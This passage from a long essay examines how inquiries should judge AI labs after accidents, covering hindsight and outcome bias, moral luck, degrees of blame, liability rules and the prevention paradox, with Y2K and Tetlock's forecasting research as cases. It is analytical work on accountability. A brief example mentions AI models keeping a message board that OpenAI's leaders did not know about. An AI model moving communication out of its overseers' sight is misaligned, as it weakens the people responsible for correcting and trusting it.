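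By this formula, carrying on was reasonable if the pause would have cost $150 million and unreasonable if it would have cost $50 million. This is true both in model A, where the disaster would probably have happened even with a pause, and in model B, where a pause would certainly have prevented it. One can object that the formula gives a lab's lost profits the same weight as harm to strangers, but a stricter standard would still require an estimate of the risk as it looked beforehand.

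### Hindsight bias

Anyone judging a past decision has to make that estimate after learning what happened. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, measured how much knowing the outcome affects such estimates. Students in Israel read short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a supposed outcome, which was different for each group.

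Students who didn't know the ending gave the British a 34% chance of victory, while those who read that the British had won gave them 57%. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won gave the Gurkhas a 38% chance, compared with 21% among those who didn't know the ending. In all 24 such comparisons, people rated an outcome as more likely if they believed it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

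Some of that increase could be sensible learning, since the result of a war is evidence about how strong the armies were. But Fischhoff also asked people to answer as if they hadn't known the outcome, and they still rated it 9.2 points higher than people who didn't know. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. A remark that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" seemed much more relevant to students who believed the British had won.

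People misremember their own forecasts too. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were. Afterwards, when people thought an event had occurred, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. So an engineer who recalls worrying about a test may be sincere but mistaken, and a dated message is much better evidence.

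Later research suggests that the bias is real but modest. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures the typical spread of people's answers). *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault et al., 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. These averages could be too high if journals preferred to publish positive results.

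Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60. In *Hindsight Bias* (2025), Seda and colleagues found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons. The bias varies too much for an investigator to correct for it by subtracting 10 points from every estimate.

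### How a small shift can reverse a verdict

Even a modest bias matters when a verdict depends on a threshold. Kamin and Rachlinski told 76 Stanford students about a city that could pay someone $100,000 a year to watch a drawbridge in winter and raise it if the river threatened to flood. A flood would cost $1 million, so by Hand's formula the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

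Some students heard the evidence at a planning hearing, before the city had decided, and only 6 of 25 (24%) would have hired the operator. Others heard almost the same evidence at a mock trial, after the city had hired nobody and a flood had damaged a bakery, and 15 of 26 (58%) found the city liable. Many students put the chance at 5% or 15%, close enough to the threshold that a small change of opinion could reverse their verdict.

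The trial setting itself may have encouraged students to look for someone to blame. Kamin and Rachlinski also acknowledge that people may underestimate dangers that haven't yet materialised, in which case the students at the planning hearing misjudged the risk. But negligence depends on what seemed reasonable beforehand, so the city could fairly complain whichever group was wrong.

In *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, Kneer and Skoczen report a similar pattern in ten experiments with 2,043 people. Participants thought harm had been more probable if it occurred, and therefore judged the person who caused it more negligent and more culpable. But hindsight raised estimates of probability without affecting judgments of negligence in one experiment from *The Detrimental Effect of Hindsight, Culpable Causation, and Gender Biases*, a study of mock jurors prompted by trials of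 mass shooters' parents.

### Outcome bias

People can also judge a decision more harshly because it turned out badly, even when they know exactly how risky it was. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation on a man in pain. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs, success raised the rating by 0.70.

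This can't be hindsight bias, because the students knew that the risk was 8%. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but outcomes affected those seven students' judgments too.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people instead of twenty students, and each person read only one ending. The decision's average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The difference was 1.10 standard deviations when the doctor had decided and 0.77 when the patient had. It also appeared among the 44 people who said the outcome shouldn't count. Unlike Baron and Hershey's students, most participants thought the outcome should count, so an inquiry can't assume that its readers accept the distinction between a bad decision and a bad result.

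Baron and Hershey found a related effect with gambles. People rated a choice 5 points lower, on a scale from −30 to 30, when they learned that the rejected option would have turned out well. A finding that a pause would have prevented a disaster gives readers this kind of information, so it could make the decision to carry on look worse than it was.

Baron and Hershey point out that outcomes are sometimes legitimate evidence, as does *Hindsight Evidence*, a law review article. Suppose an investigator thinks a lab's system was equally likely to have had a 1% or a 10% risk of disaster. After a disaster, the chance that the risk was 10% rises to 10/11, or about 91%. That is a good reason to look harder at what the lab knew. But if the records already show that its staff had every reason to believe the risk was 1%, the disaster doesn't make their belief less reasonable.

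### Do warnings help?

Kamin and Rachlinski tried to correct the bias in a third group, who heard the same trial. The judge told them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of ways the events could have turned out differently. These instructions made almost no difference, and 14 of 25 (56%) still found the city liable. Earlier researchers had also failed to remove the bias by warning people about it, asking them to try harder or paying them for unbiased answers. They had more success when they made people write down reasons something else might have happened.

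More recent results are a little more encouraging. Conklin (2022) tested a warning given before the evidence. According to JD Supra, people who heard the warning gave significantly lower estimates of the likelihood of injury than people who read the same cases without it. Timing can't fully explain the difference from Kamin and Rachlinski's results, because the judge in their study also gave some of the instructions at the start.

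Weber, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, found that a simple warning worked for novices rating an offender's risk of reoffending, and that experts showed no significant bias even without one. But they divided only 49 experts among three conditions, so they could easily have missed a moderate bias. Expertise doesn't guarantee protection, since a 2016 study summarised in Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* found hindsight bias in professional judges. A warning takes little effort and is worth giving, but it's safer to use some assessors who don't know the outcome.

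### Rebuilding the file

An investigator can reconstruct what the decision looked like beforehand in four steps:

1. Collect everything the decision-makers had at the time, with the date each person saw it. Leave out later discoveries, and also later labels. "The alert before the breach" was just an alert when it arrived.
2. Count the similar warnings that came to nothing. For OpenAI's alert of 27 June, this means finding out how many earlier alerts on-call staff had traced to security tests, and how many of those had mattered. Dismissing an alert after 200 harmless ones is easier to defend than dismissing it after three.
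3. Give the file to assessors who don't know how the case ended, mixed with files from cases that ended harmlessly. Ask them to estimate the risk, say what they would have done, and write down how events could have gone either way.
4. List what the decision-makers could have found out but didn't, and what it would have cost them to do so. Then give a second group of assessors the file with whatever the decision-makers should have found added to it.

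The harmless files matter because assessors who see only one file will guess that something went wrong. Kamin and Rachlinski raise the same problem about a proposal to split trials so that jurors would judge a defendant's conduct before hearing about the accident. If the case is famous, the investigator may have to change names and details, or use assessors who already know the outcome and then treat their estimates with more caution.

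The second step is the easiest to neglect, because investigators usually start from the disaster and collect only the warnings that pointed to it. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter described this problem in her book on the attack on Pearl Harbor. In *Hindsight bias*, a later account of his research, Fischhoff recalls that people blamed the naval commander, Admiral Kimmel, for missing signals buried in noise.

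### The false alarms

Suppose an AI lab's software flags 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and 10 of them belong to people who will attack someone unless stopped. Reviewers find the conversations alarming in 8 of those 10 accounts and in 5% of the other 9,990. They see signs of an imminent plan in 4 of the 10 and in 0.2% of the rest. Suppose also that reporting a would-be attacker to police prevents the attack one time in five. All these figures are invented.

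| Rule for reporting | Accounts reported | Future attackers among them | Chance that a reported user is a future attacker | Reports per attack prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every flagged account | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 5,000 |
| Alarming conversations | about 508 | 8 | 1.6% | about 320 |
| Signs of an imminent plan | about 24 | 4 | 17% | 30 |

When the reviewers read the attacker's conversations, the chance that the account's owner would attack someone was 1.6%. About 500 other accounts looked just as alarming that year, and their owners attacked nobody. Once an attack has happened, though, alarming conversations make it seem obvious that the lab should have known.

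The false alarms disprove the claim that the lab must have known an attack was coming, but the lab may still have been wrong not to report the account. Reporting every alarming conversation, rather than only imminent plans, means about 484 more reports a year and prevents 0.8 more attacks, or roughly 600 extra reports for each attack prevented. Some people would accept that many unnecessary police visits to save several lives. Others would object that police may mistreat the people they visit, that users may stop confiding in a chatbot, and that officers who receive hundreds of useless reports may stop reading them carefully.

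We should therefore judge the lab's rule separately from how its staff applied it. OpenAI's rule in June 2025 required "credible and imminent planning", which resembles the narrowest rule in the table. To judge whether the rule was reasonable, an investigator would need to know how many accounts OpenAI would have reported to the police under a broader one, and how often such reports prevented violence. Whether reviewers applied the rule correctly to the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account depends on what her conversations contained.

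### What the lab should have found out

One objection to judging people only on the information they had is that it rewards those who avoid finding out. OpenAI's staff saw alerts before the Hugging Face breach partly because the company monitored its models. A lab with no monitoring would have had no alerts to show, and could have said truthfully that it knew nothing.

Chockler and Halpern deal with this by defining a degree of blame. For each situation the agent thought possible before acting, they multiply the agent's degree of responsibility by the probability the agent gave that situation, then add up the results. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, only one rifle has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

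By this measure, a marksman who was wrongly certain that his rifle held a blank would have no blame. Chockler and Halpern therefore allow us to replace what the agent believed with what the agent should have believed. In their example, a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The doctor's degree of blame is zero based on what he knew, but high if he should have read about the danger and checked the patient's blood pressure.

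Here is the same calculation for one of the three labs whose systems crashed the payment network. Before the release, the lab thought its system was probably sound, but a one-day test would have revealed the flaw.

| Situation | Lab's degree of responsibility for a crash | Probability without the test | Probability with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's system has no flaw | 0 | 60% | 0% |
| Only this lab's system has the flaw | 1 | 10% | 25% |
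| All three systems have the flaw | 1/3 | 30% | 75% |

Without the test, the lab's degree of blame is 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.2. With the test, it is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.5. If the lab should have run the test, we use 0.5, so skipping the test doesn't reduce its blame. Neither number shows whether releasing the system was reasonable, because neither calculation includes the alternatives.

Hindsight can also make it seem that the lab should have run the test that would have revealed the flaw. Investigators know after the accident which test that was, but the lab had to choose among many possible tests without knowing. We should therefore judge its decision to skip a test, like any other decision, by what it knew at the time. Suppose a test costs $1 million and looks for a flaw that would cause $500 million of harm. If the test had a 1% chance of finding such a flaw in time, it was worth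 $5 million, and skipping it was unreasonable even if it would have found nothing. At a 0.1% chance, the test was worth only $500,000, so skipping it was reasonable by Hand's formula even if it would have prevented the accident.

In a large organisation, some staff often know things that the people in charge haven't been told. The OpenAI leaders who handled the outage of 5 July didn't know about the models' message board, although on-call staff did. It would be unfair to judge those leaders as if they had known, unless they should have asked. But we can judge the company on everything its staff collectively knew, because it was responsible for getting warnings to the people who could act on them.

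Some labs may still prefer not to test for dangers, since a missing test result is hard to use against them. An inquiry could discourage this by announcing in advance that if a lab skips a standard test or deletes its records without a good reason, the inquiry will assume that the test or records would have shown a danger.

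## Whether results should count in blame

Suppose two AI labs each release a model after running only half of the standard safety tests. Neither has a good excuse, and each release has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. A user of one model happens to type a request that triggers a hidden flaw, and a hundred people die. Nobody types such a request into the other lab's model before engineers replace it. Assessors who didn't know the outcomes would rate the two decisions the same, because the records of them would be identical. Yet most people who knew the outcomes would probably blame the unlucky lab more, and the law would treat it far more harshly.

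If we are only rating decisions, rating the same decision differently because of its result is outcome bias. But blame may depend on more than the quality of a decision, and philosophers have argued for fifty years about whether it does.

### The puzzle

The philosophers Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams set out the problem in two papers in the 1970s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), Williams expected the phrase "moral luck" to sound like a contradiction, because most people accept something like the control principle. Under this principle, we can judge people morally only to the extent that what we judge them for depends on things under their control. For example, we stop blaming a woman for stepping on our toes once we learn that somebody pushed her. The principle implies that two people who differ only in things neither controlled deserve the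 same judgment.

But we also blame a murderer more than a would-be murderer whose bullet missed because the victim tripped. Neither gunman controlled whether his victim tripped, just as neither lab controlled what its users typed. This is resultant moral luck, where "luck" means a lack of control rather than a small probability. The disaster would still count as luck if its chance had been 95%.

The puzzle mainly concerns agents who were already at fault. If two drivers take every precaution and a dog runs in front of one of them, few people think that driver deserves more blame. Similarly, if both labs had run every reasonable test, we would have little reason to blame either.

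Nagel thought the control principle threatened much more than our judgments about results. People also don't control the situations they face, the characters they start with or the earlier causes of their choices. If we excused the unlucky lab's bad result because the lab didn't control it, we might also have to excuse both labs for skipping the tests, since neither chose to have impatient investors. Nagel concluded that the area left for moral judgment seems to shrink to "an extensionless point".

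### The case for equal blame

Michael Zimmerman answers by separating the scope of responsibility from its degree. The unlucky lab is responsible for a hundred deaths and the lucky lab for none, so the unlucky lab is responsible for more things. But both are blameworthy to the same degree, because they took the same risk for the same reasons.

Enoch and Marmor, in *The Case Against Moral Luck*, reach a similar conclusion about two drunk drivers, Arnold and Brian. Both run a red light, but only Brian kills a pedestrian. They accept that Brian's drive was a worse event than Arnold's, but an earthquake that kills more people is also a worse event, and nobody is to blame for it. They also accept that we may have good reason to treat the drivers differently, because punishment and public condemnation depend partly on deterrence and the strength of the evidence, not just on blameworthiness. Courts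 rarely know exactly how recklessly someone drove, so the fatal crash is some evidence that Brian drove more recklessly than Arnold.

The argument from evidence has a limit in the case of the two labs, because the disaster adds no evidence once investigators have complete records from both and find no difference. Enoch and Marmor acknowledge that other evidence could even show that lucky Arnold was the more reckless driver.

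A weak point in their argument is that they assume the control principle instead of defending it. They say only that rejecting such a plausible principle requires very strong reasons. Enoch later offered some support by comparing moral judgments with judgments of rationality. When a basketball coach chooses who takes the last shot of a tied game, we can assess her choice by the odds she faced, whether or not the shot goes in. It is unclear why we couldn't assess a lab's conduct the same way.

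Zimmerman also applies his view to luck in circumstances. He would say that a third lab, which had no model to release but would have skipped the tests if it had had one, is just as blameworthy as the other two, although there is nothing it is responsible for. Hartman, in *Accepting Moral Luck*, objects with the example of Charles, who has a job and has never gambled recklessly, but would gamble away the family's savings if he lost the job. An angel tells his wife what he would have done, and she blames him for it. Charles would find this bewildering, because he has done nothing of the kind and thinks such gambling is wrong. Hartman takes this as evidence that Charles isn't blameworthy for what he would have done.

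The objection is persuasive, but it doesn't apply to the two labs that released their models. We can refuse to blame anyone for choices they never faced and still hold that two agents who made the same choice are equally to blame. Hartman calls this the asymmetry view and says it is the most popular response to the puzzle.

### The case for blaming the unlucky lab more

Hartman's best-known argument is against the asymmetry view. Three people each plan a murder and have one chance to fire. Sneezy sneezes and never pulls the trigger. Off-Target fires, but the bullet hits a bird. Bulls-Eye fires and kills her victim. Hartman claims that Sneezy is less blameworthy than Off-Target, although the only difference between them is the sneeze. If luck can make Sneezy less blameworthy, he argues, it can also make Off-Target less blameworthy than Bulls-Eye.

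To apply this to AI, suppose another lab decides to release its half-tested model, but a flood closes its data centre that morning and the lab abandons the project. If the flood makes this lab less blameworthy than the lucky lab, then what a user typed could make the lucky lab less blameworthy than the unlucky one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies. One is that Sneezy and Off-Target are equally blameworthy, since both had settled on murder. This seems right for the flooded lab too, if its records show that it had approved the release. The other, from Eduardo Rivera-López, is that we should accept moral luck only where we couldn't hold anyone responsible without it. Everybody acts in circumstances they didn't choose, so we have to accept that kind of luck, but we can blame people without counting results. Hartman thinks this second reply assumes what it needs to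 prove. Even so, Hartman's own argument depends on our blaming Sneezy less than Off-Target, and many people won't.

Michael Otsuka accepts moral luck only for people who could have avoided blame altogether. Either lab could have done so by running the tests. Each gambled by skipping them, and in his view people who gamble with others' safety become more blameworthy if they lose. This explains why a bad result seems to matter for a careless lab but not for a careful one. But Zimmerman's distinction offers another explanation. Losing the gamble adds to what the unlucky lab is responsible for, and may mean it should pay for the damage, without making its choice any worse.

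Michael Moore points out that we resent people who cause harm more than people who merely risk it, and that we feel guiltier when we cause harm ourselves. He thinks the best explanation is that causing harm makes people more blameworthy. His argument depends on these feelings responding to the harm itself, not to something else that people infer from it. Psychologists have tested whether they do.

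### What the unlucky lab owes

A third position separates blame from how an agent should respond to causing harm. Williams describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Bystanders may be horrified, but only the driver can feel what Williams calls agent-regret. It includes the thought that he would much rather have acted differently, and often a wish to make amends. We would try to console him, but we would think less of him if he felt no more than a bystander. Susan Wolf describes a virtue of taking responsibility for the consequences of one's actions, even beyond what justice demands.

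On this view, the two labs can have different duties even if they are equally blameworthy. The unlucky lab has to apologise to the families, help repair the damage and contribute to the cost. The lucky lab has no victims to apologise to, but it should still admit what it did and start running the tests.

Enoch and Marmor doubt that agent-regret is always appropriate. They imagine two identical handles, one of which will save a hundred people while the other does nothing. You can pull only one, you guess wrong, and the hundred people die. They think it would be irrational to reproach yourself, because you know for certain that you did nothing wrong. In ordinary accidents, people can rarely be so sure, and this uncertainty may be partly why agent-regret is reasonable.

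But the duty to pay doesn't depend on anyone's feelings, so it can apply to a company. Enoch and Marmor point out that someone who loses money on a sound investment isn't to blame, but nobody has to reimburse her. Who should bear the losses from a risk is a question of fairness. A lab that would have kept the profits from a successful release has a weak case for leaving strangers to bear the losses from a bad one.

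Critics such as Darren Domsky reply that we expect the unlucky agent to feel worse or do more, and also judge that agent to be more blameworthy. Williams himself drew the more radical conclusion that either moral value is sometimes a matter of luck or it isn't the supreme kind of value, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* explains. An inquiry doesn't need to settle that, but it needs to know whether Domsky is right about how people judge.

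### What people say when they compare

*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) tested which facts affect different moral judgments. Each participant read eight short stories. In one, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. The versions differed in whether she wanted to burn her partner's hand, whether she believed the weld would burn it, and whether it did. Separate groups of 160 people judged how wrong the act was, whether it was permissible, how much blame Jenny deserved and how much punishment. The table shows how much of the variation in average ratings each factor explained.

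| Judgment | What the agent believed | What the agent wanted | Whether harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

People therefore largely ignored the result when judging whether an act was wrong, but not when judging blame or punishment. That would support Moore and Domsky if the participants were reacting to the harm itself.

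Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck* (2019), tested whether people still blame an unlucky agent more than a lucky one when they see the two side by side. In their first story, a mother leaves her two-year-old standing next to a full bath for five minutes while she answers the phone. In one version the child drowns, and in the other he is still standing there when she returns.

When 196 people each read only one version, those who read about the drowning blamed the mother more (by 0.39 standard deviations) and wanted to punish her more (by 0.79). But when 95 other people read both versions, 87% gave the two mothers the same blame rating. A second story, about a toymaker who doesn't test his paint for lead, gave similar results, and 83% of the 320 people who read both endings blamed the two toymakers equally.

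For punishment, however, only 64% of participants treated the two mothers equally, and only 55% the two toymakers. So even when they could see that the conduct was the same, a large minority thought unlucky people should receive harsher punishment.

Kneer and Machery also investigated why the result mattered to people who read only one version. In a further study with 566 participants, those who read that the child had drowned put the chance of an accident at 59% on average, compared with 47% among those who read that he hadn't. They didn't think the unlucky mother had known more about the danger, but they were more likely to think she should have known. In the toymaker story, the result had no significant direct effect on blame once these differences were accounted for, but it still had a direct effect on punishment. The experiments by Kneer and Skoczen mentioned earlier suggest a similar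 explanation.

This weakens Moore's argument from resentment. People may resent the unlucky lab more because they think it took a bigger risk, though in our example it didn't. But the studies have limits. The participants were Americans recruited online, and in the side-by-side experiments on the mother and the toymaker, the bad ending always came first. People who see both stories together may also give equal ratings just to look consistent. The wording may matter too. Kneer and Machery asked how "blameworthy" people were, while Cushman asked how much "blame" they deserved, and unpublished results suggest that "blame" is more sensitive to outcomes.

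Later researchers have partly supported both sets of results. In a review in *Mental states*, Kupfer et al. (2026) report that people weigh intentions and outcomes differently when judging wrongness, blame and punishment, and that outcomes can change what people think was in an agent's mind. Nobes et al. (2023) point out that most researchers have varied intention and outcome, but few have varied negligence. This gap matters for AI accidents because labs rarely intend harm, and the dispute is usually about how careful they were.

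No survey can show whether the unlucky lab is more blameworthy, since most people could be wrong. But the experiments suggest a way to present the case fairly. An inquiry could describe the disaster alongside another lab's release that carried similar risks but caused no harm, and ask readers what the unlucky lab did that the other lab didn't.

### Luck in whether the act made a difference

A lab's causal role can also depend on luck. Suppose a rival was about to release a model with the same flaw, and that model would have killed the same hundred people a week later. Those people would have died within the month even without the unlucky lab's release, so the release's probability of necessity for their deaths that month is 0. Without the rival, it would be 1. The lab had no control over its rival's plans and may not have known about them.

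If blame depended on making a difference to the outcome, the rival's recklessness would make the unlucky lab less blameworthy, which is hard to accept. Someone who thinks results matter could instead use something like the NESS test to count every harm a lab actually caused. Blame would then depend on which theory of causation is correct.

Sara Bernstein's examples show why that is a problem. In one, two assassins shoot a victim, and either shot alone would have been fatal. In the other, the victim is hardier and dies only because both shots hit. Bernstein and Carolina Sartorio think that people who contribute more to a harm can be more responsible for it, but which assassins contributed more can depend on the theory of causation. A theory based on what would have happened otherwise can give the larger role to those who shot the hardy victim, since each shot was necessary. Chockler and Halpern's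 measure gives each of them a score of 1, and each assassin in the first example 1/2. A theory on which causes transfer energy to their effects can give the larger role to the assassins in the first example.

Matt Talbert argues that this makes it implausible that blameworthiness depends on results. A better theory of causation wouldn't change anyone's mind about how wicked the assassins were. He concludes that if the size of someone's causal contribution doesn't affect how blameworthy they are, the outcome doesn't either. Talbert's argument leaves open what each assassin is responsible for, which fits Zimmerman's distinction well. A finding about whether a pause would have prevented a disaster can help establish the scope of a lab's responsibility, but it doesn't measure how badly the lab behaved.

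A death that someone tried but failed to cause can still affect how people punish him. In another of Cushman's experiments, a runner sprinkles poppy seeds on a rival's salad, wrongly believing that the rival is fatally allergic to them. In one version, nothing happens. In the other, the salad already contains hazelnuts, which the rival is allergic to, and he dies. The attempt was the same in both versions and caused no harm in either. Yet 34.5% of participants gave the would-be poisoner no prison time when the hazelnuts killed his rival, compared with 19.5% when nobody died. In a second sample, the figures were 45% and 16%. Cushman suggests that once people have found the real cause of a death, some of them stop considering what anyone else intended. However, he tested only one pair of stories, and the participants who did choose a punishment chose similar sentences in both versions.

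The June lab in the payment network example could benefit in the same way. Its flawed system did no damage only because the March crash had already led to a repair. If an inquiry names the March lab as the cause and stops there, readers may overlook that the June lab took the same risk.

Enoch and Marmor discuss a similar case, in which White plans to kill Orange but finds that Green has already done it. They think we hesitate to blame White as much as Green mainly because we can't be certain that White would have gone through with it. That doubt doesn't apply to the June lab, which did launch its system.

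### Penalties for harm and penalties for risk

Herstein, in *Legal Luck*, defines legal luck as a case where someone's legal position depends on facts they didn't control. Such cases are common in law. Cushman gives the example of two drunk drivers under 2008 Massachusetts law. The one who hit a tree could expect a $250 fine, while the one who killed a girl faced at least two and a half years in prison. American law also usually punishes murder more severely than attempted murder, although the Model Penal Code, an influential model statute, recommends punishing some attempts as severely as the completed crimes.

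Enoch argues in *Luck Between Morality, Law, and Justice* that if there is no moral luck, there should be no legal luck either. But the law has purposes besides matching legal consequences to blame, including compensation. Economic arguments about incentives also apply whether or not results affect blame.

Suppose 100 labs each make a careless release with a 5% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. On average, five will cause a disaster. If the law makes labs pay only for harm, those five pay $1 billion each and the other 95 pay nothing. If it penalises the risk instead, all 100 pay $50 million each. Before the releases, each lab's expected payment is the same under both rules, so in principle they give labs the same incentive to be careful.

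Under liability for harm, a lab with a 5% chance of causing a $1 billion disaster has an expected cost of $50 million if it can pay in full, but only $10 million if it has just $200 million. If victims can prove causation only half the time, the expected cost for a lab that can pay in full falls to $25 million. A regulator that penalises skipped tests doesn't have to prove what would have happened with better testing, which avoids most of the difficulties with the probability of necessity.

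Liability for harm has advantages too. It compensates victims, and a court needs to examine only the releases that went wrong. A regulator would have to estimate the risk of every release, and nobody can measure the risks of AI models as precisely as in this example. Friedman, in *Moral Luck*, notes that an assassin who missed may have lost his nerve, so punishing successful assassins more could reflect our imperfect knowledge. The same reasoning would support treating the unlucky lab more harshly if regulators had no other evidence of how careful each lab had been. This reasoning is weaker if labs have to keep test results and release approvals that regulators can inspect.

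Compulsory insurance would combine some features of both rules. An insurer that could judge the risk would charge each careless lab about $50 million, plus the insurer's own costs, and pay the victims of the five disasters. Every careless lab would pay for the risk it took, and victims wouldn't go uncompensated because a lab went bankrupt. Where a catastrophe could be too large for any insurer to cover, the government would have to pay for the remaining losses or prevent labs from taking the risk.

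The choice of rule also determines how much attention near misses receive. If labs pay only for harm, the lucky lab owes nothing and has little reason to tell anyone about its skipped tests. The EU's reporting duty for high-risk AI systems also leaves out near misses, because it covers only incidents that led to harm. If the law penalises risk, a near miss can be evidence of an offence. Near misses are also more common than disasters. If 30 of the 100 careless releases end in a near miss and five in a disaster, a regulator that studies both can learn from 35 cases instead of five.

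Penalising every near miss would encourage labs to hide them. It would be better to penalise skipped tests and failures to report, and to be more lenient with labs that report promptly. Regulators would also have to find out why each near miss ended harmlessly. A lab may have been well prepared if two safeguards were still working when its engineers caught the problem. But if disaster was avoided only because no user typed the wrong request, the lab was lucky, and the regulator should treat its carelessness as seriously as if people had died.

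## Judging claims that events proved a policy right

Suppose a lab pauses after an incident and no disaster follows. Supporters of the pause say it worked, and critics say there was never any danger. The absence of a disaster can't show who is right, because it is what we would see whether the pause prevented one or was unnecessary. People often call this the prevention paradox. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose used the phrase in 1981 for something slightly different, that a measure can greatly benefit a population while doing little for each person who adopts it.

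Rose's version fits the pause example too. When the risk of disaster is 30% without a pause and 20% with one, the probability of sufficiency is between 1/8 and 3/8, so each pause that passed without a disaster probably made no difference. Yet if labs pause after each of 100 incidents, they will have about ten fewer disasters than if they had carried on. A lab can therefore defend its policy of pausing without claiming that any particular pause averted a disaster.

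Calm is also weak evidence about whether there was any danger. Suppose we are evenly split between those figures and a sceptic's view that the risk was 1% with or without a pause. Calm after a pause had an 80% chance on the first view and a 99% chance on the second, so our confidence in the first should fall from 50% to about 45%. If the labs had carried on, the same calm would have lowered it to 41%. Supporters are wrong to treat the calm as proof of the danger, because it makes the danger slightly less likely to have been real, but a five-point drop is too small for critics to treat as a refutation. We learn more from people who faced the same danger without the precaution.

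### The year-2000 bug

Early programmers saved memory by storing only the last two digits of each year. By the late 1990s many people feared that computers would read 2000 as 1900 and fail. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) puts the worldwide cost of preparing at up to US$500 billion, while The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* puts it at around US$300 billion. In the first hour of the new year, the worst failure reported from Australia or New Zealand was a bus ticket machine that printed the wrong date.

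This case is easier to judge than most because some places had prepared very little, and people had predicted what would happen there. Quiggin recalls in *Y2K* that most commentators expected dire results outside the English-speaking world, while a minority predicted that even unprepared schools, businesses and countries would be fine. Italy's official Y2K committee first met in February 1999, and a British task force advised travellers to avoid the country for five weeks around the new year. Italy had no serious trouble, and small firms and schools that had done nothing had few or no problems.

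Defenders of the spending have offered two explanations. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* argues that less prepared countries depended less on computers and were more used to coping when things went wrong. That may be true of very poor countries, but Quiggin calls it absurd for Italy. The Conversation argues more convincingly that suppliers sent out software patches worldwide, so other people's work protected those who did nothing. Quiggin replies that the official advice had been to check vast numbers of individual devices, which a patch made elsewhere could not do. If patches had been enough, Australia could have relied on them too.

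Quiggin had publicly doubted the threat in 1999, so he is judging his own forecast, but the reply is good. Italy's experience shows roughly what happens when a country repairs its critical systems and fixes the rest as it breaks, but not what would have happened if nobody anywhere had written a patch. Programmers could have prevented a disaster even if most of the money was wasted, provided that a small part of the spending produced most of the benefit.

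The sceptics also had evidence before 2000. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Nobody reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, so Gartner's estimate implied that none would fail in 2000 either. Quiggin argues that incentives discouraged people from reconsidering. Someone who advised waiting could at best save their employer some money and risked being blamed for any failure, while someone who advised full repairs could credit the repairs if nothing happened.

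### Experts whose forecasts failed

Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from specialists in world politics over years and went back to the specialists afterwards. He reported in 1999 that forecasts made with at least 80% confidence were right only 45% of the time. Most of the specialists who had been wrong kept their theories, and many said they had been almost right. Those who had expected Quebec to leave Canada could point to the 1995 referendum, in which 49.4% voted for separation. Those who had expected Soviet hardliners to keep power could point to the 1991 coup, which might have succeeded with more competent plotters.

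Tetlock calls these close-call counterfactuals. The defence is sometimes fair, as when a referendum finishes 50.6 to 49.4. But the specialists used it selectively. They accepted close calls that excused their own failed forecasts, and tended to reject those that implied their favourite explanation of the past had nearly failed.

In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalls how American experts reacted to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Liberals had feared that President Reagan was pushing the Soviets back towards Stalinism, and conservatives had thought the system could not change. Neither side expected reforms as radical as Gorbachev's, yet afterwards nearly everyone felt they had been right in some way. Conservatives, for example, said American pressure had forced the change.

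Imagining alternative histories in detail partly helps, but it introduces its own error. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2017, first published in 2001) found that experts with strong theoretical commitments were more likely to reject claims that history had nearly gone differently. Many experts in the experiments surprised themselves when they worked through particular what-if scenarios. For the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, experts who divided the more violent endings into kinds, such as a war confined to the Caribbean or one that spread, gave those endings a higher total probability than experts who judged them all at once.

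Someone assessing a pause could make the same mistake. Suppose a person puts the chance that a pause averted a disaster at 20%. If asked about five mutually exclusive ways disaster could have happened, the same person might give each a 10% chance, which adds up to 50%. To guard against this, an investigator should describe the uneventful histories in as much detail as the disastrous ones and make all the probabilities add up to 100%.

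### Chip export controls

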